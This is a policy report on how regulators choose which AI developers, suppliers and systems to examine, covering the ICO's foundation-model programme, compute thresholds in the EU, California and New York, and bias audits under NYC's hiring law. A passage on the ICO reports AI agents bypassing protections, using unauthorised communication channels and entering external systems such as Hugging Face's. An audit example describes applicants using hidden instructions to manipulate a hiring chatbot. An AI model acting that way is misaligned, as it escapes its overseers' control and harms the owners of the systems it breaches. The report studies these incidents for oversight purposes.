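The ICO then set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products are built. It picked 11 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and xAI. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO considered the risk that a company was breaking the rules, its share of the UK market and its use of higher-risk training data.

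These criteria largely follow the formula of likelihood and size, but they depend less on a company's history than complaints do, because a developer can use risky training data from its first day. The ICO's list included DeepSeek, for example, although few people in Britain had heard of the Chinese company before January 2025.

Market share is a less reliable guide. The ICO had good reason to start with the largest companies, but a list based on share will tend to leave out developers that publish models for other companies to download and build into their own products. Such a developer may have few British customers of its own while many people in Britain use its model under another name. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba both publish models this way, and neither is among the eleven.

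### What the ICO examined and what changed

*Mind the gap*, Jameson's comparison of British and European expectations, lists five topics that the ICO examined: transparency, the lawful basis for using personal data, people's rights over their data, whether models themselves contain personal data, and "special category" data, which includes information about health, religion and ethnicity. Accuracy, the problem raised when a chatbot invents facts about a real person, isn't on the list, although the ICO had discussed it with the industry in one of its 2024 consultation rounds.

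The ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, inform people meaningfully about it and enable them to exercise their rights. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that developers must also show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. This last requirement matters because researchers increasingly report that they can extract training data from models. The extracted text may include email signatures, passwords and the keys that give software access to other systems.

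Special category data was the hardest topic. The law forbids companies to process it unless one of a list of conditions applies, and Jameson explains that none of them neatly fits model training. Yet a developer that collects text from much of the web can hardly avoid collecting some. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has proposed tolerating incidental collection case by case if, among other conditions, the developer did not intend it, could not easily have foreseen it and takes steps to stop the data spreading.

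On 8 October 2026 the regulator announced that ten of the eleven companies had made changes or committed to make them. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) lists clearer information for the public, stronger mechanisms for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. The regulator had become the Information Commission eight days earlier, with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It still uses the initials ICO.

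Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users and now explains the different purposes for which it processes personal data when developing a model. This is useful because a person whose blog ends up in the training data may never have opened an account. The article also reports that Apple said it would add details about its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and to the assessment in which it weighs its own interests against people's rights.

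Both examples are changes to documents. Anyone can check whether a privacy policy has improved, but an outsider can't tell from Apple's description whether its filters remove what they should. The ICO is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises, and because it chose the largest developers, a few promises could affect a great many people. In *Millions of UK AI users* (January 2026), the ICO estimated that 18 million people in the UK use AI and said its work had already led Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta to change generative AI products.

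The programme also revealed a problem that no choice of companies could solve. The ICO acknowledges that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and it is raising the matter with the government. If the whole industry's training methods cause the problem, an eleventh developer would probably have it too. In that case, after examining the first few companies, a regulator learns more by testing how well the remedies work than by examining more companies.

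### The pause on xAI

xAI made no commitments under the programme, because the ICO paused its work with the company after opening a formal investigation into the chatbot Grok. According to Poireault, the ICO is investigating both X.AI LLC and X Internet Unlimited Company. It is looking at how they processed personal data in relation to Grok, and at the system's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos. The investigation was still under way in October.

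The ICO had good reasons to pause. A company under investigation must be careful about what it volunteers, and an informal exchange about privacy notices could undermine a formal case or be unfair to the company. An investigation also gives the regulator stronger powers on the matters it covers.

But the pause changes what the ICO examines as well as how. An inquiry into sexualised images may never cover the questions that the other ten companies answered, such as how a company tells people about training data or handles requests to delete it. Because of the pause, xAI is the only one of the eleven without published commitments on the programme's topics, even though it worried the ICO enough to prompt an investigation. The ICO could close this gap by resuming the programme when the investigation ends.

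### The ICO turns to AI agents

In January 2026 the ICO considered how AI agents might develop over the next two to five years. In its *Next steps*, it committed to workshops with industry and said that a planned statutory code on AI and automated decisions would have implications for agents. In May it told ministers that it would also write guidance specifically on agents (ICO, 2026).

By October some of the risks had become more pressing, and the regulator had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and gained access to external systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stan's article summarises the message from Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as "Autonomy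 is not an excuse for poor compliance".

Alongside the developers' commitments, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of agents. It closed on 20 November. The ICO will draw on the answers for its guidance and the statutory code.

The ICO approached some organisations because of reported incidents and let others come forward through a call for evidence. Starting with incidents is quick and leads to organisations with something to explain, but it over-represents those whose failures became public. A company that tests its agents thoroughly and publishes the results may attract more questions than one that doesn't test them. A call for evidence has a different bias, since a company that gives an agent access to customers' records without much thought is unlikely to respond.

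Neither exercise was an audit of the companies that deploy agents. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, examines one industry in more detail. It describes how advertisers use or explore language models and agents, including advertising in chatbots, shopping services run by retailers and agents that act for consumers, and sets out what the law requires. The ICO plans to monitor the market and engage with the industry. It has also made increasingly personalised chatbots a priority, including those people use for role-play and companionship, and is conducting research with the public about them.

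### Choosing a subject before the companies

Regulators can also reduce their dependence on companies' records by choosing a subject first and then finding organisations to ask about it. The EDPB does this every year in its coordinated enforcement framework. National authorities agree on a subject, and each one that chooses to take part selects organisations in its own country and decides whether to send a questionnaire or open a formal investigation.

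| Year | Subject of the EDPB's coordinated enforcement |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Public bodies' use of cloud services |
| 2023 | The position of data protection officers |
| 2024 | People's right of access to their data |
| 2025 | People's right to have their data erased |
| 2026 | Duties to inform people about the use of their data |

None of the five subjects was explicitly about AI, but four concerned duties or roles that also exist in companies that use AI. Some of these duties are difficult for model developers. A shop can erase a customer's record by deleting a row in a database, but a developer may have no reliable way to remove one person's details from a trained model. An authority could learn about that problem from the 2025 exercise only if it put such a developer on its list. An authority that sent the questionnaire to hospitals, shops and insurers would have learned a lot about how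 they erase records, but little about erasing data from models.

The main advantage of these exercises is their scale. In 2024, 30 authorities took part and 1,185 organisations answered their questions about the right of access. No authority could have covered as many alone. But a questionnaire that makes sense to all those organisations has to be fairly general, so it can't cover in detail how one language model handles an access request.

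The EDPB has dealt with generative AI separately. In April 2023 it set up a task force on ChatGPT so that national authorities could exchange information about enforcement, and in February 2025 it extended the task force's remit to AI enforcement in general. This is a sensible use of specialists, provided that the task force examines companies as well as sharing information.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates financial services and markets. For *Beware the gap* (2024), it asked 23 licensed companies in retail banking, credit, insurance and financial advice to list their uses of AI. They reported 624 uses, either in operation or in development, as of December 2023. More than half were less than two years old or still in development, so ASIC would have learned little about them from past complaints.

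ASIC also kept generative AI in the review, unlike the ICO in its recruitment audits. Generative AI was still a small part of total AI uses, but it made up 22% of those in development. ASIC found that nearly half of the companies had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even more had none on telling consumers about AI. Because 61% of the companies planned to use more AI in the next year, ASIC could warn them while they still had time to improve their controls.

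The review covered only AI that affected consumers directly or indirectly, which excludes many internal tools and much of what a trading firm does. ASIC also chose only four parts of the industry, leaving out others it regulates, such as pension funds and stockbrokers. The 23 companies supplied the information themselves, and it was ten months old when ASIC published it in October 2024. Still, readers can tell quite precisely what ASIC didn't examine, which is harder when a regulator selects companies with a confidential score.

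ASIC also found that many companies relied heavily on models from other businesses, and that not all of these companies had suitable arrangements for managing that reliance. The review did not include the businesses that supplied the models.

### Suppliers outside the regulator's reach

A data protection authority can often audit a supplier directly, because its remit covers whoever handles the personal data. The ICO's audit of companies that sell technology to schools shows why this is useful. Burges Salmon's *ICO spotlight on edtech* reports that almost 70% of the suppliers were "controllers" for at least some of the processing, meaning they decided why and how to use the data and bore the main legal responsibility for it. Most had thought they were only processing data on the schools' instructions. Some had used children's data to develop products or for purposes related to AI. Those that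 misunderstood their role had often also failed to identify a lawful basis. Auditors who visited only the schools would probably have heard the suppliers' mistaken account.

Financial regulators generally oversee the companies they license. A bank needs a licence, but a company that sells it a fraud detection model may not. The regulator can ask the bank how it chose the supplier, what the contract allows and how it tests the product. But if the bank doesn't know how the model works, the regulator may have nobody else to ask.

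In the US, the Bank Service Company Act lets the main federal bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, has no such power. Credit unions are lenders owned by their members, and many are too small to build their own technology. Congress gave the NCUA temporary authority over suppliers ahead of the year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date, but let it lapse at the end of 2001. The NCUA can now examine a supplier only if the supplier agrees.

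In a May 2025 report on AI in financial services, the Government Accountability Office found that the NCUA couldn't examine technology suppliers, even though credit unions increasingly relied on them for AI. So if a credit union and a bank bought the same lending model from the same company, only the bank's supervisor might be able to examine that company. The GAO repeated a recommendation, first made in 2015, that Congress consider giving the NCUA this power. It also found the NCUA's guidance on model risk too limited in scope and detail.

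Credit union trade groups have opposed giving the NCUA power to examine suppliers, largely because they expect members to end up paying for it. Their objection is reasonable where bank regulators already examine the same suppliers, since the NCUA could use those findings. But bank regulators may never examine a supplier that sells mainly to credit unions, and such a supplier is more likely to be small and new than one that also serves banks.

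### How well UK firms know the AI they buy

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, have tried to measure how much firms rely on AI suppliers. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026) is their fourth survey of the subject. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026).

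Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of these bought-in systems, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. Both figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a *Financial Times* story. If both percentages cover the same firms, at least 5% of firms claim to understand a supplier's system deeply while relying mainly on the supplier's assurance that it is safe.

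The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous survey, found that third parties provided a third of all AI uses. Reliance on suppliers has probably grown since then, but it is unclear by how much, because the 2024 figure covers every use and the later figure of 53% covers only the most important systems. Even in 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete understanding.

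About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire in 2026, compared with 118 respondents in 2024. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms. Participation appears to have been voluntary. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a law firm's notice to clients, says all firms "are encouraged" to respond by 31 July. A firm that doesn't know what its suppliers' software does might not respond because the questions would be hard to answer, so the true level of understanding could be lower than 24%.

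The survey could still help supervisors choose which firms to visit. Eighty percent of respondents had deployed AI agents, so looking for firms with agents would hardly narrow the list. Asking about autonomy would narrow it much further, because only 2% gave agents a high degree of autonomy. That is about two firms out of some 100, which a supervisor could examine in a few weeks.

The survey also found that three suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported for cloud services and computing power. In 2024 the top three accounted for 73% of reported cloud suppliers, although the categories may not match exactly. A faulty update from one of these suppliers could affect many firms at once. Wraight reports that techUK, a technology trade body, thinks sovereignty over technology depends on control and choice. The survey's findings are not reassuring by that standard, because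 few firms understand the systems they buy and most rely on a small number of suppliers.

### The UK regime for critical suppliers

In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 allows the Treasury to designate a supplier to financial firms as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then demand information from the supplier and direct it to act. Under their rules, in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with a disruption and report serious incidents.

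The rules have no effect on a supplier until the Treasury designates it. In January 2026, a year after the rules came into force, Parliament's Treasury Committee found that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. The committee wanted it to designate the critical AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026, and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI in general. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected this description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. A regular survey partly supports her, but it can't replace examining the suppliers. Any supplier that the Treasury has designated since the committee's report has been under the rules for less than a year.

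The EU moved faster under a comparable law. In November 2025 its financial supervisors named 19 critical technology suppliers. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Banks get some of these models through the three cloud services, so European supervisors may learn something about how banks obtain them, but less about how they behave.

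The UK test concerns financial stability, so even a full list of designated suppliers would leave much AI unexamined. A company could sell six lenders a credit-scoring model that is unfair to thousands of applicants without threatening the financial system, and the regime would probably not cover that company. The FCA could question the lenders, but it would have to rely on what they knew about the model.

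The same limit applies to a large developer. Suppose a British bank assesses borrowers with a language model from one of the ten companies that made commitments to the ICO. The ICO has asked the developer about personal data. If the Treasury designated the developer, financial regulators would check that it could keep its service running. The bank would still be responsible for finding out whether the model judges borrowers accurately and fairly, but four in five firms in the survey relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

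## Setting coverage by compute, revenue and size

A regulator that picks companies one at a time has to defend each choice. Legislators can avoid this by setting a numerical threshold and imposing duties only on developers above it. The main laws on frontier models use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the American ones add the developer's annual revenue. Both are easier to determine than how dangerous a model is. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models.

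### How to count training compute

Legislators chose compute because it seemed a good guide to capability. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributed AI's advances mostly to developers putting more resources into training. On that view, the frontier models of any period are generally those trained with the most compute.

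A developer can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of training data. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model says that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A developer can also estimate compute from the number of chips used. If 30,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations a second and do useful work 40% of the time, they need about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations.

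The DeepSeek figure is a problem for the committee's reasoning. The committee listed DeepSeek's R1, which the company built from V3, as an example of a frontier model, but V3 took only about a thirtieth of the compute at which California's law begins to apply. R1 would fall within the law only if DeepSeek had used about 29 times as much compute to turn V3 into R1 as it had used on V3 itself.

### The thresholds in the EU, California and New York

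| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue | No test | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| Does the developer's own fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes, following California |
| Who can change the compute number? | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Legislature | Legislature |

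The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. According to the Act's recitals, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning before release and for generating synthetic training data. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

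The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change by the developer. A model that starts at 8 × 10^25 operations can cross the threshold when its developer adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. A start-up that uses little compute to fine-tune another company's frontier model probably doesn't become a "frontier developer", because the definition refers to the compute the start-up itself has used or intends to use.

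California then divides frontier developers by revenue. A large developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. A smaller developer has to publish only basic facts about the model, but it must also report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Because the threshold uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company that took in $50 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 wouldn't face the heavier duties until January 2028.

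New York's original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs to train, but the final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the revenue threshold also matches California's. The governor signed the amended law on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

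The European Commission can change the threshold without a new statute, and the Act lists better algorithms as a reason to do so. California twice considered similar arrangements. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set compute thresholds, including a separate one for fine-tuned models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In September 2025, legislators removed that power, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns.

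The state's Department of Technology now recommends changes every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. There is a good democratic argument for leaving the decision to the Legislature, since the number determines which companies risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a bill can take most of a year to pass, and the compute needed for a given capability can fall substantially in that time.

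### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* after *t* years, or about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year. The requirement falls tenfold in about 15 months.

The result depends heavily on the rate.

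| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after one year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 36-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 months |

The slowest rate comes from an earlier study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The fastest rate is hypothetical and assumes that a sixfold gain now takes six months.

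There is some reason to expect more than sixfold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined. In November, AP (2026) reported that METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about how to interpret much of it. Faster development at one company also doesn't necessarily mean that training efficiency is growing faster across the industry.

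The calculation also assumes that the compute needed falls at the same rate for every capability. The compute needed for hacking, for example, could fall much faster or slower than the average across benchmarks. The calculation also assumes that every developer has the latest methods, although the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. A company two years behind might still need the full 10^26 operations. The calculation leaves out any gains from users giving a model better tools or more time to reason, because none of the three laws counts compute used to run a model after training.

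Finally, the formula gives the least compute that a capability requires, which may be less than developers use. If developers use the compute they save to build stronger models, the newest models may stay above the threshold while models with last year's capabilities drop below it. That would matter less if society had adapted in the meantime, for instance by repairing the software flaws that last year's model could exploit, and more if the capability is hard to defend against, such as help with making a biological weapon.

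California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require new legislation. But they seem to have assumed that frontier models would continue to be trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Anthropic's models below the threshold

That assumption failed within a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, nearly the opposite of what the committee told legislators in 2025.

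Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added the same day that some models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOPs to train and that a threshold at that level could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

Anthropic's count of training compute appears to match California's. A company could make its models look smaller by leaving out reinforcement learning, but *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes training after the initial run. It is less clear whether Anthropic included the compute that a larger model used to write training data for a smaller one. SB 53 doesn't mention such compute, but the EU's recitals do. This could matter because a small model can acquire much of a large model's ability by training on its output, which is known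 as distillation. New York's original bill explicitly covered some distilled models.

Anthropic is probably still subject to SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, one model with more than 10^26 operations, and the definition has no expiry date. Kaplan's figure was for "most" models released in 2026, so some may be larger, and a commenter on the forum post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceed the threshold. Anthropic has also acted as if the law applies to it, publishing a compliance framework in December 2025, before the law took effect.

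### Covering a company without covering its models

Even so, most of the duties in SB 53 apply only to models above the threshold. If a large developer has one model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and a newer, more capable one trained with 8 × 10^25, most of the duties apply only to the older model.

| Duty or protection under SB 53 | Older model, 2 × 10^26 | Newer model, 8 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
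| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Report when the developer releases the model | Yes | No |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Voluntary |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Protection for safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |

Staff are protected in both cases because the law's whistleblower section defines catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, which don't have to reach the 10^26 threshold. An employee who warns the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger from the newer model is therefore protected, even though the company doesn't have to tell the state about that model.

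Large developers often publish safety reports on models whether or not the law requires them, but the gap still matters for two reasons. First, SB 53's ban on misleading statements wouldn't apply to what a voluntary report claimed about the newer model's catastrophic risks, although other laws against deception might. Second, the state would lose evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. If the most efficient models are exempt, that evidence will come disproportionately from models that took a lot of compute to train.

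McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold had left the AI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face outside the rules. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident might have excluded it anyway.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. This makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals. The lower threshold would also remove a mismatch between the EU, where a model at 5 × 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, and California, where the same model isn't a frontier model. At a sixfold yearly gain, however, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress, roughly the time since Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025.

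### The case for numerical thresholds

Thresholds remain in use despite these problems because they are easy to apply. A developer reserves chips and plans a training run long before it knows what the model will be able to do, so under a compute rule it can learn its duties in time to prepare. Nobody has to agree on a definition of "dangerous". A high threshold also spares universities and most start-ups from having to work out whether the law applies to them. The $30 billion asset threshold that US bank regulators use to focus their guidance on model risk is similarly easy to apply, because a bank can read its total assets off its balance sheet.

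SB 53 calls for the Department of Technology to favour simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. Training compute is a fairly simple measure that developers can apply early, but Anthropic's disclosure shows how hard it can be for outsiders to verify. Developers usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons, and Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders could therefore easily have concluded that SB 53 covered models that were exempt. A state could fix this fairly cheaply by requiring covered companies to report the compute of every foundation model confidentially and having inspectors check the figures against records of chip use.

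Compute totals can also be misleading when developers store numbers with different numbers of digits. Many chips work faster on shorter numbers, and SB 53 counts each operation the same regardless of the number's length. Two developers could therefore rent the same chips for the same period and report totals that differ by a factor of two or more.

Revenue is easier to verify, and a revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork meant for large ones. But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product yet has little revenue, so it would have only the lighter duties in California even if its model were the most capable in the world.

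### Alternatives to a compute threshold

A law could instead cover models that show a particular capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. This addresses the danger directly and wouldn't become outdated just because training became more efficient. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies, and the result depends on which tools the testers give the model and how hard they try. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to try hard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would set up government evaluations of advanced models and allow officials to block dangerous ones. Such a system would still need an inexpensive way to decide which models to evaluate.

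One possible basis for coverage is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it to set limits that developers would adopt voluntarily, and Kaplan considers its advantages and drawbacks for that purpose. A better training algorithm improves loss at the same compute, so a threshold based on loss would capture gains that a compute threshold misses. But it wouldn't capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at science and coding. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and make up the difference with reinforcement learning.

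Another approach is to regulate the company and apply the law to all its models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for this and suggests that spending on AI research could determine which companies to cover. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and more than 500 AI staff. These measures would cover a well-funded laboratory even if it had no sales. The initiative also includes a capability test, which a new state commission would define, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

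Company-based rules are more stable than compute thresholds because a large developer rarely becomes small within a year. But they can be wasteful if they require the same work for a minor translation model as for a frontier model. California may face this problem soon. In November 2026, experts and officials recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If "all" includes a five-person start-up, the standards will have to be light or vary with risk, and legislators will again need a way to distinguish between companies.

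Under the EU's third option, designation, the Commission can classify a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as posing a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. This is the most flexible method, but officials have to notice the model, gather evidence and be willing to defend their decision. The British Treasury's slowness to designate critical suppliers suggests such a power may go unused.

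Legislators can combine these methods. In California, the most useful change would probably be to lower the compute threshold that identifies frontier developers and extend incident reporting to all their foundation models. The fuller duties could apply to any model that performs about as well as one the law already covers, however much compute it took. Developers already run the tests needed for that comparison, although someone would have to check that they ran them properly. These changes would still miss a small company that built a dangerous model with very little compute, so the state would also need a power of designation like the EU's.

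## Choosing what the audit checks against

Auditors can examine the right company and system and still miss a danger that no audit criterion covers. New York City and Illinois both require independent AI audits but set very different criteria. The city gave auditors of hiring tools a formula to calculate, while Illinois will have auditors check frontier developers largely against safety frameworks that the developers write themselves.

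### Documents, outcomes and capabilities

An auditor can check a company's documents and processes, measure the outcomes of its system, or test what the system can do. An auditor could do any of these for a hypothetical chatbot that interviews job applicants and recommends some of them to the employer.

| What the auditor checks | Question | Answer for the invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and processes | Does the supplier have a policy on bias, and does a manager review it every year? | Yes |
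| Outcomes | Did the chatbot recommend men and women at similar rates last year? | Yes |
| Capabilities | Can applicants get a recommendation by typing hidden instructions into their answers? | Yes |

Only the last answer reveals a problem, so an auditor who had to answer only the first two questions would report none. But capability tests are hard to do well. The auditor has to think of the right test, and a failed attempt to trick the chatbot may only mean that the auditor lacks the skill. Outcomes are easier to interpret, but they don't exist until people have used the system. Document checks work before launch and for almost any technology, and they quickly expose a company that has no plan.

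Auditors who certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, check whether management processes exist (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development. A customer can infer from these certificates that the companies have procedures for managing risk, but not that a particular model will refuse to help someone break into a bank.

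The accounting scholar Michael Power is the best-known critic of audits that favour whatever is easy to document, a criticism associated with his book *The Audit Society*. In 1996, as quoted by Verma and colleagues, he described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, companies rearrange their work to produce records an auditor will accept. In AI, a committee's approval of a model is easy to document in minutes. Recording how an agent behaves over hundreds of steps takes far more work, and the record may be out of date after the next update. An auditor with only a week will therefore probably review the minutes rather than the agent's behaviour.

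Records are still useful despite Power's criticism, because without them an auditor has to rely on what staff remember. But the criticism is a reason to look closely at audits that require a measurement, which should be harder to satisfy with paperwork. New York City's law is a good test of whether they are.

### The impact ratio in New York City

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must check each tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates that it uses the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

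The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

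A ratio of 0.8 just satisfies the four-fifths rule that British recruitment suppliers also used, but the city sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with Local Law 144, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

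How the auditor groups applicants can completely change the result. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. The following invented figures show how merging data can go wrong.

| Position | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 160 of 200 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
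| Analyst | 40 of 200 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 195 of 400 (49%) | 0.98 |

The tool favours men for both jobs, but more of the women applied for the job that was easier to get, so the combined figures look almost equal.

The median can be just as misleading. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. Gerchick and colleagues warn that employers set their own cut-off scores, so the published ratio may not reflect how an employer uses the tool.

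Missing data adds more uncertainty. If another 25 applicants in Gerchick and colleagues' example didn't state their sex, the auditor would still report an impact ratio of 0.8 for women. But if all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 of 125 and their impact ratio 0.64. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.04.

### What the ratio leaves out

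The formula leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, so a tool could reject every applicant over 60 without affecting any ratio that the law requires. Gerchick and colleagues report that earlier researchers attributed the law's lack of focus on these characteristics partly to industry lobbying. Auditors may also exclude a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. A ratio based on three people is statistically unreliable, but the exclusion mostly removes Indigenous groups from the results.

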